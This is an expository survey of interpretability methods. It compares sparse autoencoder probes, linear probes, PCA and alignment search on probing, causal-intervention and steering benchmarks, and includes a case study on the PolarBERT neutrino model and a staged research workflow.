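With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an autoencoder probe had the highest validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding options can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy. Suppose the best ordinary classifier has a true AUROC of 0.90 and the autoencoder probe 0.88, and each validation score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The autoencoder probe then has the higher validation score about 24% of the time, and choosing it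 in those cases lowers the expected test score by 0.005.

The researchers expected autoencoders to do better under difficult conditions, since a probe on a few meaningful latents should overfit less. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels and, for eight tasks, changed the kind of text in the test set. The autoencoder probes had no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Flipping labels or changing the text made the validation data less like the test data, so for those conditions the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one autoencoder probe and found that logistic regression did better on average.

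A latent can be narrower than its description suggests. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test set used French translations. The best latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French. It fired on the English words and not at all on the French ones.

In another experiment, a weak baseline made the autoencoders look better than they were. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that autoencoder probes had a small advantage when they used each latent's highest value over all tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoder's win rate against last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the comparison favored the autoencoder probes, which drew on every token in the text rather than only the last. When the researchers added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to attend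 to, the win rate fell to 8.7%.

The set-up somewhat favors ordinary probes. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, argues that even an ideal autoencoder might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. The researchers chose layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there on average, and the model may represent some of the concepts more clearly at other layers. An ordinary probe can also combine any number of weakly related features, while a sparse probe is limited to a few latents.

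The three-feature model shows the effect of that limit. Suppose the concept is "f1 or f2", with p = 0.05, and an ideal autoencoder has one latent per feature that detects it perfectly. The best single latent misses about half of the positive cases and has an AUROC of 0.76. The ordinary probe along −f3 reaches 0.95, and a sparse probe with two latents reaches 1. Whether the autoencoder outperforms the ordinary probe therefore depends on how many latents the researcher allows. With 128 latents, the limit is unlikely to matter for simple concepts, but it may matter for complex ones such as logical entailment.

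In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The test set used different datasets and jailbreaks from the training set. It also contained harmless requests that looked harmful, such as instructions to list synonyms for words in a dangerous prompt.

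A linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the new datasets and jailbreaks. The best single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on new examples from the same sources, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new datasets and jailbreaks. The team had predicted that they would do better. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

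The problem arose partly because the autoencoder had discarded information. On familiar data, a linear probe trained on the reconstructions scored only 0.002 below one trained on the original activations, but on the new data the gap was 0.048. Tests on familiar data can therefore fail to show that a reconstruction has lost information about a concept.

Autoencoders look better on SAEBench. *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, October 2026) tested a new design on its 36 sparse-probing tasks. The autoencoder first applies a learned linear transformation, and then each latent uses one direction for both reading and writing. In Gemma 2 2B, it beat released TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders at both layers tested. But on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues its advantage was marginal, and with a larger dictionary it lost to a Matryoshka autoencoder at one of the layers.

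The 36 tasks come from eight datasets covering subjects such as professions, product reviews and news topics. The probes average each latent over the whole text, which suits concepts that recur throughout a passage. Noroozi and colleagues also report that their autoencoder beats the original activations, but the probe on those activations could use only a few coordinates. A full linear probe combines all 2,304, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier ones in which autoencoders did worse. They write that improved autoencoders have answered the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues, but their own gains on the same datasets are marginal and only weakly support this claim.

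### Finding a variable that the network uses

A detector can be accurate without corresponding to anything the network uses, so other comparisons score tools by intervening on the features they find. The 2024 benchmark CausalGym did this for linguistic tasks. The second track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more kinds of task. The section on ablation covered the benchmark's circuit track.

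For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that a model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. The track scores tools separately on each variable. Suppose one question has options P, Q, R and S, with the second correct, and another has options W, X, Y and Z, with the fourth correct. Copying only the position from the second question into the first should make the model answer S, while copying only the answer letter should make it answer Z. The score is the percentage of swaps that produce the expected answer.

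The tools differ in which directions they can swap. Distributed alignment search learns directions for the variable by intervention. The other tools start with a fixed set of directions, and researchers train a mask to select which ones to swap. These directions may be the activation's own coordinates (which the benchmark calls neurons), principal components, or an autoencoder's latents. The simplest baseline swaps the full activation. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, added a baseline that swaps a random subspace of the same size as the one alignment search uses.

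These are the scores for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Tool | Colour questions, letter | Colour questions, position | Science questions, letter | Science questions, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) |
| Masked neurons | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 82 (99) | 63 (80) |
| Masked latents | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 70 (89) | 54 (70) |
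| Masked principal components | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 78 (98) | 64 (81) |
| Full activation | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 63 (100) | 43 (74) |
| Random subspace | 19 (28) | 33 (33) | 18 (27) | 33 (33) |

The colour questions contain their own answers ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), while the science questions, from the ARC Easy dataset, require knowledge taught in school.

An edit with no effect scores 33 on position in the table, the same as the random subspace, because in one of the three kinds of question pair only the option letters differ, so copying the position should change nothing. At some layers, swapping the full activation always transfers the letter, so a tool can score near 100 for the letter at its best layer without having isolated anything. The averages and the position scores are more informative.

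### Why PCA and autoencoders change places

On the letter variable, autoencoder latents score higher than principal components on the colour questions (73 against 57) but lower on the science questions (70 against 78). Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA had too little data on the colour task, which has only 110 training questions, against 2,251 for the science task.

A hundred activations yield at most 99 principal components, while the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Alignment search used 1,152 directions for the letter, because token representations take up many dimensions, but only 16 for the position. For the position variable, PCA and the autoencoder scored almost the same on the colour questions (52 and 51).

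The other tools' scores fit this explanation. PCA's score for the letter was 21 points higher on the science questions than on the colour questions, while the scores of latents and neurons differed by only two or three. Neurons need no fitting, and the autoencoders, from Gemma Scope, were already trained. But the two tasks differ in more than size, and PCA reached 96 at its best layer even on the colour questions, so the shortage of data can't have hurt it equally at every layer.

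More training data doesn't always put PCA ahead. In a third task, RAVEL, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. With about 30,000 training examples, sparse autoencoder latents beat principal components by one to three points in all six combinations of model and variable, though neurons still beat both.

The scoring method puts latents at a disadvantage because the researchers swap the selected latents but keep the original input's reconstruction error. Any part of the variable in that error keeps its old value and counteracts the swap. Neurons and a complete set of principal components have no reconstruction error. The masks also had no penalty for selecting many directions, so a high score for masked neurons shows that some set of coordinates, possibly a very large one, contains the variable.

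### What supervision adds

The masks are trained on the same expected answers as alignment search, so the 22-point gap between alignment search and latents on the colour questions must have a cause other than supervision. A poster on the benchmark nevertheless summarises the results as a large win for supervised methods. Mueller and colleagues describe alignment search as the only supervised method for constructing directions. It can construct directions for the variable, while a mask has to choose among directions constructed for another purpose, such as reconstruction.

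Alignment search also trains on what the benchmark measures, which is the network's answer after a swap. Such training can produce effects that the network doesn't normally have, as the previous section explained. Alignment search's lead on the benchmark is good evidence that it is the best of these tools for controlling a named variable, but weaker evidence that the network uses the directions it finds.

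Muratore and Mathis tested how much the labelled examples contribute. Their method also learns a subspace by swapping, but a researcher specifies only the possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. For position, the possible answers are the question's four option letters, and the rule is that the first question should take the second question's position. The method gets everything else from the model's output probabilities.

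The usual training data combines carefully chosen question pairs with correct answers. One experiment, on position in the colour questions at layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, varied these two components separately.

| Training target | Chosen pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91.4 | 90.1 |
| Model's own probabilities | 89.9 | 89.9 |

Shuffling the pairs lowered the score by at most 1.3 points. Without a list of pairs, the method could use all 383 suitable questions instead of 108, which raised its score to 90.8 without correct answers as targets. This is practically the same as full supervision, since repeated runs differed by about half a point to a point. Taking the swapped values from a narrower range of questions lowered the score more, to 84.2. On these questions, variety in the data mattered more than expert labels, as long as the researcher could state how the variable's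 values affect the answer.

A researcher who wants to know what a model represents should train on the model's answers, including its mistakes, rather than on the correct answers. Gemma 2 2B gets about a fifth of the science questions wrong. Muratore and Mathis took activations from questions it had answered wrongly and swapped them into its runs on other questions. A subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred the model's wrong answer in 85.9% of cases, compared with 72.1% for one trained on correct answers. The subspace trained on correct answers still scored slightly higher on the benchmark's measure (71.5 against 70.0), because that measure leaves out questions the model gets wrong and rewards correct answers.

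Better unsupervised tools may narrow the gap too. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into thousands of regions, each with a centre and ten directions along which its activations vary. The regions are fitted to 100 million unlabelled activations. On the benchmark, this method beat the autoencoders, beat masked neurons on five of eight tasks, and was often competitive with alignment search. The autoencoders' poor results may partly reflect their use of the same directions everywhere in activation space, so other unsupervised methods need not do as badly.

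A more flexible tool can score higher without giving a more trustworthy result. Arad and colleagues report that adding nonlinear steps to the training of alignment search raised its average score on RAVEL in Llama 3.1 8B from 75 to 84 for continents and from 58 to 70 for countries. They warn that a flexible enough tool may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the network, much as a powerful probe can memorise labels.

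The benchmark also tests for the carry variable in two-digit addition, which records whether the last digits add up to ten or more. In Gemma 2 2B, none of the original tools averaged more than 33 on this variable, and a random subspace scored 26. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may not use a carry at all, or may encode it nonlinearly. When every tool fails on a variable, the researcher should question whether the model has it before looking for a better tool.

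### Changing behaviour

In steering, the researcher wants to produce a chosen behaviour without copying it from another input, as swapping does. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, compares tools on detecting and steering named concepts. According to Noroozi and colleagues' summary of its results, simple baselines were highly competitive and several supervised methods outperformed sparse autoencoders. Steering also favours supervised tools because they can fit a direction to the requested concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder can succeed only if one of its existing latents matches that concept.

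The comparison by Shafran and colleagues removes that advantage, since neither tool in it uses labels. To steer with a region, they move the activation part of the way towards its centre μ:

h′ = (1 − α)·h + α·μ

where α is between 0 and 1. In most settings this steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B better than autoencoder latents did, typically with about twice the score for coherence and for matching the concept. One possible reason is that the centre is a place where activations normally occur. Adding a large multiple of a latent's direction has no such target and can push the activation far outside its usual range.

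Muratore and Mathis compared subspaces of equal size at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The task was to make the model answer a colour question as if the right option were in a position the researcher chose. In each subspace, they trained a small controller that turns a request into an edit.

| Subspace | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Trained for swapping and steering together | 94.8% |
| Principal components | 83.9% |
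| Alignment search | 81.7% |
| Random | 34.2% |

The first subspace had an advantage because its training included requests like those in the test. Principal components did slightly better than alignment search, even though PCA was 25 points behind on swapping positions in the benchmark. The best subspace for transferring a variable between inputs is evidently not always the easiest to steer in. Sadeghi and Becker similarly found that the best directions for reading and steering differed. The comparison did not include an autoencoder. Steering was much harder for the carry in addition problems, where even joint training reached only 63.7% (chance was 50%).

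### Discovering concepts without labels

In all the tasks so far, the researcher had named the concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders might be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, and some researchers who reported the negative results found examples of this in their own work.

Smith and colleagues found a spurious correlation in their data before they trained their final probes. One of the sparse autoencoder latents that best separated harmful requests from harmless ones detected question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this and other formatting differences, but they aren't sure they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes. The autoencoder therefore contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect result by helping to clean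 its training data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One autoencoder latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later found that they could have discovered this without an autoencoder, because an ordinary probe applied to 2.8 million tokens of general text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

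Kantamneni and Engels note in their post that their alternative might miss a misleading feature that was only the second or third most relevant. An ordinary probe returns one direction, and the texts that activate it most mainly reflect its largest component. In the France and Paris example from the section on probes, the mean difference was f1 + 0.45·f2. An ideal autoencoder would list two latents, with average differences of 1 for France and 0.45 for Paris, so the confound would have its own entry. Kantamneni and Engels also found the work considerably easier with an autoencoder, because public tools already provide descriptions and examples for its latents.

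In one case, a sparse autoencoder did better than an ordinary logistic regression probe even in a fair comparison. The CoLA dataset labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and one latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from the labels on a quarter of them. Logistic regression also flagged many of the wrong labels, but where the vote and the labels differed, the latent matched the vote much more often.

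A probe trained on faulty labels learns some of their faults, whereas a latent is learned without the labels and so can differ from them more freely. The latent and the probe were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the latent's only advantage was in finding labelling errors. The language models' vote may also be wrong for some sentences, since native speakers who checked the labels earlier disagreed with only 13% of them.

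Smith and colleagues point to other promising uses for sparse autoencoders, such as generating hypotheses about labelled collections of text and auditing models for problems nobody has specified. For both, a researcher needs a list of candidates more than a perfect detector, and some candidates can be wrong as long as a later test removes them. In a 2026 position paper cited by Noroozi and colleagues, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue on these grounds that autoencoders are mainly useful for discovering concepts, despite their limits in steering and circuit analysis.

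The argument explains why a sparse autoencoder can lose on 113 labelled tasks and still help its users find flaws in their data. The evidence for it is less systematic, because the examples of dataset flaws are individual cases, with no count of the flaws the autoencoder missed or measure of the time it saved. Among other unsupervised methods, independent component analysis returns interpretable directions with less compute, and Shafran and colleagues judged the regions their method finds easier to interpret than autoencoder latents. In their experiments, on average 75% of the latents active on a text had no obvious connection to it.

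### Positions on sparse autoencoders

After the study of harmful intent, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues write that one negative result would not have been enough to justify this, but other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and most of the clear successes came from narrow or contrived tasks. The team argued that if autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which they beat simple methods.

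The team kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and recommended that researchers study the autoencoders' known faults instead of pursuing small gains in reconstruction. Later in 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, another set of dictionaries for others to use.

Researchers who continue to develop sparse dictionaries have different goals. Noroozi and colleagues want latents that match concepts more closely, and as of October 2026 they leave it to others to address the gap with supervised tools in steering and localisation. Peng and colleagues want researchers to use autoencoders for a different job. Kantamneni and Engels think it reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious form of autoencoder, but see little evidence that the current form is useful. They suggest a benchmark that gives researchers only a short time to investigate a dataset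 or model, and think autoencoders might perform best on it.

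## One network examined with all four tools

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) applies all four tools to the same activation of one network, PolarBERT, so it can show how their results fit together, which benchmark scores don't. PolarBERT's inputs are measurements from a physics experiment, so the researchers could calculate most of the concepts they looked for instead of having people label them.

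### A neutrino detector and a vector of 256 numbers

IceCube is a neutrino detector at the South Pole, made of 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of ice. When a neutrino interacts in the ice, the sensors record flashes of light, which physicists use to work out the direction the neutrino came from. Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy (2024) built PolarBERT, a transformer that can learn this task.

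PolarBERT reads an event as a sequence of up to 127 pulses, much as a language model reads tokens. Each pulse has a time, a charge (the amount of light), a sensor number and a flag that marks whether it is auxiliary. Auxiliary pulses are more likely to be noise because no neighbouring sensor recorded a signal at about the same time. In a clean event, they make up less than 5% of the pulses and less than 5% of the charge.

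A special token at the start of the sequence collects information from the pulses over eight layers. Its final activation, a vector of 256 numbers, is the only input to the direction head, a small output network that predicts the neutrino's direction. No information can reach the head by another route, so interventions on the vector are easier to interpret than most.

### Data splits and fixed rules

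The researchers ran a million simulated events through the network. They used 75% to train the autoencoder, 10% to check its reconstructions, 7% to find candidate latents, 6% to test the candidates and 2% for interventions. They never tested a latent on events they had used to choose it.

They also set the criteria in advance:

1. A latent became a main candidate for a concept if it had an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery events.
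2. It had to keep separating events with and without the concept after the researchers matched them on pulse count, total charge, number of non-auxiliary pulses and true direction. They then confirmed the result on the test events.
3. It counted as causal for the direction head if removing it raised the angular error, the angle between the predicted and true directions, by at least 0.05° on events with the concept. The increase also had to exceed the average for 20 control latents with similar firing rates by two standard deviations, and to be specific to those events.

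The autoencoder used BatchTopK, with 1,024 latents and an average of 16 active per event. It explained 99.4% of the variance. The researchers chose its settings without concept labels.

### Three descriptions of the same vector

The clearest latent responded to bright, clean events. It separated them from dim events dominated by auxiliary pulses with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.79 after matching on variables that included total charge. The drop makes sense because the latent responds partly to brightness. A second latent responded to auxiliary activity, with an AUROC of 0.84. When the researchers added artificial auxiliary pulses to events, the second latent's activation rose and the first one's fell, which supports both interpretations.

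A rejected latent shows why the strongest activations are a poor basis for a name. In the 1% of events that activated it most, clean events were 15 times as common as in the whole sample, about the same as for the bright-clean latent. But its AUROC was only 0.60, and 0.51 after matching. The 0.75 rule can also reject genuine latents, however, if they fire on only a small share of clean events. A latent that fires on a fifth of clean events and on nothing else has an AUROC of 0.6.

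PCA found a similar structure in its tenth component. The table gives AUROCs on the test events and, in brackets, the lowest value after matching.

| Concept | Latent | Tenth principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Clean events | 0.911 (0.787) | 0.846 (0.727) |
| Events dominated by auxiliary pulses | 0.840 (0.854) | 0.847 (0.845) |
| High total charge | 0.532 (0.516) | 0.848 (0.750) |

The autoencoder used separate latents for clean and auxiliary events, while PCA put them at opposite ends of one direction. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs at least two latents to cover both ends of an axis. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found many such pairs with nearly opposite directions in language models.

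PCA's description may be closer to how PolarBERT represents event quality. As the share of auxiliary pulses grew, the average activation of 194 latents fell fairly steadily and that of 135 others rose, which looks more like one continuous axis than two separate features. But a plot of the first two components would not have shown this axis, which was the tenth component, and the researchers needed labels to recognise what it meant.

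Linear probes detected concepts for which no single latent passed the tests. One probe separated the quarter of events with the largest angular errors from the quarter with the smallest, with an AUROC of 0.925. A classifier that used only pulse count, total charge, two measures of auxiliary activity and the zenith angle reached 0.787, so the vector contains more information about the error than these properties do.

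Other probes predicted measures of an event's shape, such as how closely its pulses follow a line. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues report R² values of 0.46 to 0.65, although their detailed results include 0.78 for the event's duration. The best single latent reached 0.36 for duration and 0.12 or less for three of the other measures. It took 32 latents to come within 10% of the result from all the latents together for duration, and 128 to 256 for the other measures. A researcher who used only the dictionary could have concluded that PolarBERT doesn't represent the shape of events.

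### What the direction head depends on

Replacing the whole vector with its mean moved the predicted direction by 56° on average. Replacing it with the autoencoder's reconstruction moved the predicted direction by only 0.65°, so reconstruction error can't explain much of the results below.

Removing the bright-clean latent changed the angular error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for control latents. Removing all 194 latents that favoured clean events lowered the error by 0.020°. Removing control sets of the same size raised it by about 9° on average, because some of them contained latents that the reconstruction depends on heavily. Copying values of the bright-clean latent from clean events into auxiliary events had no effect either.

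The 56° is how far the predictions moved, while the 0.034° is the average change in their error, so the two aren't directly comparable. In the average, moves towards and away from the true direction cancel out. If a prediction is already 20° off, moving it by 1° in a random direction raises the error by only about 0.01° on average. The removal test is therefore good evidence that the latent doesn't make the direction head more accurate, but weaker evidence that the predictions didn't move.

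One latent had a large effect when set to zero, raising the angular error by 15.0° on bright clean events and by 10.9° on dim clean ones. Increasing it also raised the error. The latent fired on 41% of events, and its average activation rose with total charge, but it barely distinguished high charge from low in individual events. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that it supports a well-formed representation and is not a brightness signal. But zeroing or increasing any coordinate that an accurate prediction depends on would also raise the error, so these interventions don't show what the latent represents.

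Sun and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 2B. Some were hard to interpret from the text that activated them, but removing them changed how uncertain the model was about the next token. When the researchers removed the directions of all the frequently active latents and trained a new autoencoder, almost no such latents appeared, so these latents probably reflect the activations rather than a fault in training.

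To find what else the direction head responds to, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues calculated how its output changes with small changes to the vector. Of the total sensitivity over all events, 98% lay along one axis. None of the named latents had a cosine above 0.15 with that axis, but the first two principal components had cosines of 0.62 and 0.52. Those components are at right angles, so together they account for about 65% of the axis's squared length. PCA came closer than the named latents to what the head responds to, although nobody could say what the axis means.

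In the conference summary *Sparse autoencoders for a neutrino foundation model* (Ioannou-Nikolaides and Bonnet-Guerrini, 2026), this axis accounted for 0% of the direction head's sensitivity for the median event and 15% on average. A minority of events with very steep responses dominates the total. These figures don't support the paper's strong claim that the head relies on this single axis.

A linear probe predicted direction with a mean error of 61.0°, close to the head's own 59.0°, so linear methods can access the head's information. But no single latent for direction passed the tests. Direction varies continuously and has no natural "off" state, so a dictionary of rarely active latents may suit it poorly. Four more dictionaries, trained to preserve the head's output, each contained between 6 and 16 latents that affected the prediction, but none of these latents matched a named concept.

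### A second head that depends on event quality

Knowing whether an event is bright and clean should help to predict how accurate its reconstruction will be. The researchers therefore trained an uncertainty head on the same vector, without changing the rest of the network. It predicts

log(1 + angular error in degrees)

They then repeated the removals.

| Latents removed | Change in angular error, direction head | Change in prediction, uncertainty head |
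|---|---|---|
| Bright-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 latents that favour clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| Auxiliary latent | 0.00° | −0.059 |
| 135 latents that favour auxiliary events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A change of 0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error by 1.36. For comparison, replacing the whole vector with its mean changed the prediction by 0.85 on average. All the effects were in the expected direction, since the head predicted a larger error without the signs of a clean event.

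Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on which output is being considered. The direction head doesn't use the bright-clean latent, but the latent is important to the uncertainty head, even though both heads take the same 256 numbers as input. The result for the direction head applies only to that last step, since earlier layers may have used brightness to compute the direction.

Pretraining probably explains why the vector contains information about brightness. PolarBERT first learned to predict hidden sensors and the event's total charge, and then learned to predict direction. A probe for total charge had an R² of 0.997 before the training on direction and 0.960 after it, so that training removed little of the information about charge.

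The uncertainty head is also useful in practice. If physicists kept only the 20% of events with the lowest predicted errors, the median angular error would be 3.2°, compared with 20.2° for the brightest 20% and 51.3° for all events. But a linear regression on the whole vector did equally well, and the bright-clean latent did badly on its own because it fires on only about 14% of events. The researchers therefore didn't need the autoencoder to rank events, although it helped to explain the ranking.

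### Other layers and other seeds

The final layer's dictionary had no valid latent for how deep in the detector an event occurred. Its best latent had an AUROC of only 0.598. In a dictionary for layer 2, one latent reached 0.986, or 0.984 after matching. The best latent at layer 3 reached 0.925.

Probes could still recover depth from the last layer after fine-tuning. Removing the layer-2 latent changed the angular error by less than 0.01°, but this is weaker evidence than the removals at the final layer, because layers 3 to 8 can extract the sensors' positions again from the individual pulses, so the information could still reach the direction head.

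The researchers trained four autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. All the figures above come from the first. A counterpart of the bright-clean latent appeared in all four and passed every matching test in three. In all four, removing it had a causal effect on the uncertainty head, with changes of 0.19 to 0.61, but none on the direction head.

The auxiliary latent was much less reliable. It passed every test only with the first seed, and one of the other dictionaries had no counterpart to it. Removing it had a large enough effect on the uncertainty head in only one of the three dictionaries. A study with a single seed could have presented it as equally well established as the bright-clean latent.

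Groups of latents were more stable. Each dictionary had more than 100 latents favouring clean events and as many favouring auxiliary ones. Removing the auxiliary group changed the uncertainty head's prediction by almost the same amount in every dictionary, between −0.085 and −0.093. But groups can also mislead. In one dictionary, removing the clean group changed the direction head's output by about 10° because the group happened to include a latent that the reconstruction depended on.

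In language models, too, many latents fail to recur, but those that don't recur may matter little individually. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latents that do recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction.

### How far the case applies to language models

*PolarBERT, a foundation model for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (Timiryasov, Tastet and Ruchayskiy, 2025) describes a typical version of PolarBERT with 7.6 million parameters, whereas the language model Gemma 2 2B has more than 250 times as many. The autoencoder's reconstructions were also far more accurate than is usual for language models.

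PolarBERT differs from language models in ways that matter more than size. Brightness and auxiliary activity have exact definitions, so the researchers could match events on confounders, which is rarely possible with text. The direction head reads one vector, whereas a language model can often recover deleted information from other tokens. PolarBERT's head also has a single task, while a feature that a language model doesn't use on one set of prompts may matter on another. The PolarBERT results are good evidence that a network can represent a feature clearly without a given output depending on it, but they can't show how common this is in language models.

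In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied how Llama 3.3 70B represents its user's expertise. A probe was most accurate at layer 8 of 80, where it scored 0.79 against a chance level of 0.25. Transferring the difference between two conversations at that layer had only 1% of the full effect on a probe at the last layer, compared with 86% at layer 36. Part of this increase comes from the method, because fewer layers can alter a change made closer to the final probe. The study used only 28 artificial dialogues.

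*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports a related split among the latents of Gemma 2. Some latents closely matched the words that activated them and others promoted a recognisable set of output words, but few did both. Choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

Language models can also compute features that don't affect the next word. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) shows that training can produce such features because they help predict later tokens, or because the same weights process every position, so a feature that is useful at one position appears at others too. A test that measures only the effect on the next token would class both kinds as unused, even though the first kind affects what the model writes a few words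 later.

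## A workflow from coarse localisation to causal validation

PolarBERT's direction head receives only one vector, so the researchers knew where to look. A language model has many layers and token positions, and a researcher has to find the relevant ones before describing what the network represents there. The six stages below start with coarse tests of the whole network and end with careful tests of single directions. The numerical thresholds in these stages are rules of thumb.

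The compute estimates are for Pythia-1b, with 100 sentence pairs for patching and eight tokens per sentence. A run is one pass of one sentence through the network.

| Stage | Input | Output | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the question | A behaviour, and a concept if there is one | A metric, paired inputs and three sets of data | One run per sentence, plus the time to write the data |
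| 2. Localise | Discovery pairs | A few layers, positions and components | 27,000 runs, or 300 passes with gradients |
| 3. Probe | Labelled sentences | A layer profile and a candidate direction | One run per sentence and one regression per layer |
| 4. Apply PCA | Saved activations from the chosen place | Outliers, norm effects and rough dimensionality | No new runs |
| 5. Use a sparse autoencoder | A dictionary for the chosen place | A shortlist of latents | One run per text, plus about 12 hours on a data-centre GPU if there is no published dictionary |
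| 6. Validate causally | Candidate directions and unused pairs | The effect of each edit compared with controls | 1,000 runs for a candidate and four controls on 200 inputs |

### Stages 1 and 2: finding the place

In stage 1, the researcher turns a broad question, such as how a model handles agreement, into a metric and pairs of inputs. The researcher should fix both before the first intervention, because with enough metrics to choose from, one will change by chance. The researcher should also split the data into three sets. The discovery set is for patching, training probes and listing latents, and the validation set is for choosing between layers, latents and edit strengths. The causal test set, which should use different nouns and sentence templates, is for the final experiment only.

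Stage 1 ends once the model reliably shows the behaviour. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's cutoff of 75% accuracy is a reasonable minimum. Without this check, a researcher may search for the mechanism behind something the model can't do.

In stage 2, the researcher patches the residual stream at every layer and position, which takes 16 × 8 × 100 = 12,800 runs. Two corners of the resulting map are uninformative. If the paired sentences differ only in the subject, patching the subject's stream before the first layer replaces everything that differs between them, so it must transfer the whole effect. Patching the last token after the last layer must too, because the model predicts the verb from that vector alone. The map is informative at the layers in between, where the effect fades at the subject and appears at the last token.

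Patching the 128 heads and 16 MLPs at that token takes another 14,400 runs. Attribution patching needs only three passes per pair, but its top candidates still need exact patching, by both noising and denoising. The search can stop when a handful of components transfer most of the effect that the whole stream transfers at the same place, or when dividing components further only spreads the effect across more parts. Stage 2 guards against studying a direction at a place the behaviour doesn't depend on.

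### Stages 3 to 5: finding the direction

Patching transfers everything that differs between two inputs. "Secretary" and "secretaries" differ in spelling as well as in number, so an effect in stage 2 could come from either. In stage 3, a researcher who has a concept in mind guards against naming the wrong property by training a linear probe at every layer, at the positions from stage 2. The researcher also saves the mean difference, since that direction usually works better for interventions.

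To deal with near-ties, Jiang takes the shallowest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the best. That layer and the layers from stage 2 should move on to the next stage. If no probe beats both a control task and a text-only classifier, the place or the labels are probably wrong, and the researcher should go back and recheck them instead of trying more layers.

The probe and the later edit must also use the same vector, which is easy to get wrong. Jiang notes that for models like Pythia, the last vector in the standard list of hidden states is taken after the final normalisation, while an intervention on the last layer edits the residual stream before that normalisation.

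In stage 4, the researcher uses the saved activations to check how much variance the first principal component explains and whether its scores follow the activations' norms. If a few outlying tokens dominate the component, the probe needs retraining without them. Uncentred PCA on the paired differences then shows whether one direction is enough to represent the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), by Joshi and colleagues, warns that when a concept occupies several dimensions, probes trained on different datasets can return different directions, each capturing only part of the concept. If one direction is not enough, stage 6 should test a subspace. Stage 4 is finished when removing outliers no longer changes the results.

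A sparse autoencoder becomes useful in stage 5 if the concept has no name yet, or if a probe's direction may mix several concepts. Because an activation is the sum of its latents' contributions, a constant c and the reconstruction error, so is the probe's score:

w·h = z1(w·d1) + z2(w·d2) + … + w·c + w·(h − ĥ)

Comparing each term's average between the two classes shows which latents produce the probe's separation and how much of that separation comes from the SAE's reconstruction error. Without a probe, the researcher can rank latents by their estimated effect on the metric. The shortlist is long enough when the next latent adds little on the validation set. The researcher should then check each latent's label against examples that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

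### Stage 6: making a claim

In the last stage, the researcher intervenes on the candidate using the causal test set and the controls from the earlier checklist. This step guards against mistaking a description of the activations for evidence that the network uses them. If the candidate does no better than its controls, the researcher can return to an earlier stage but needs new test data, because a test set used repeatedly becomes another validation set.

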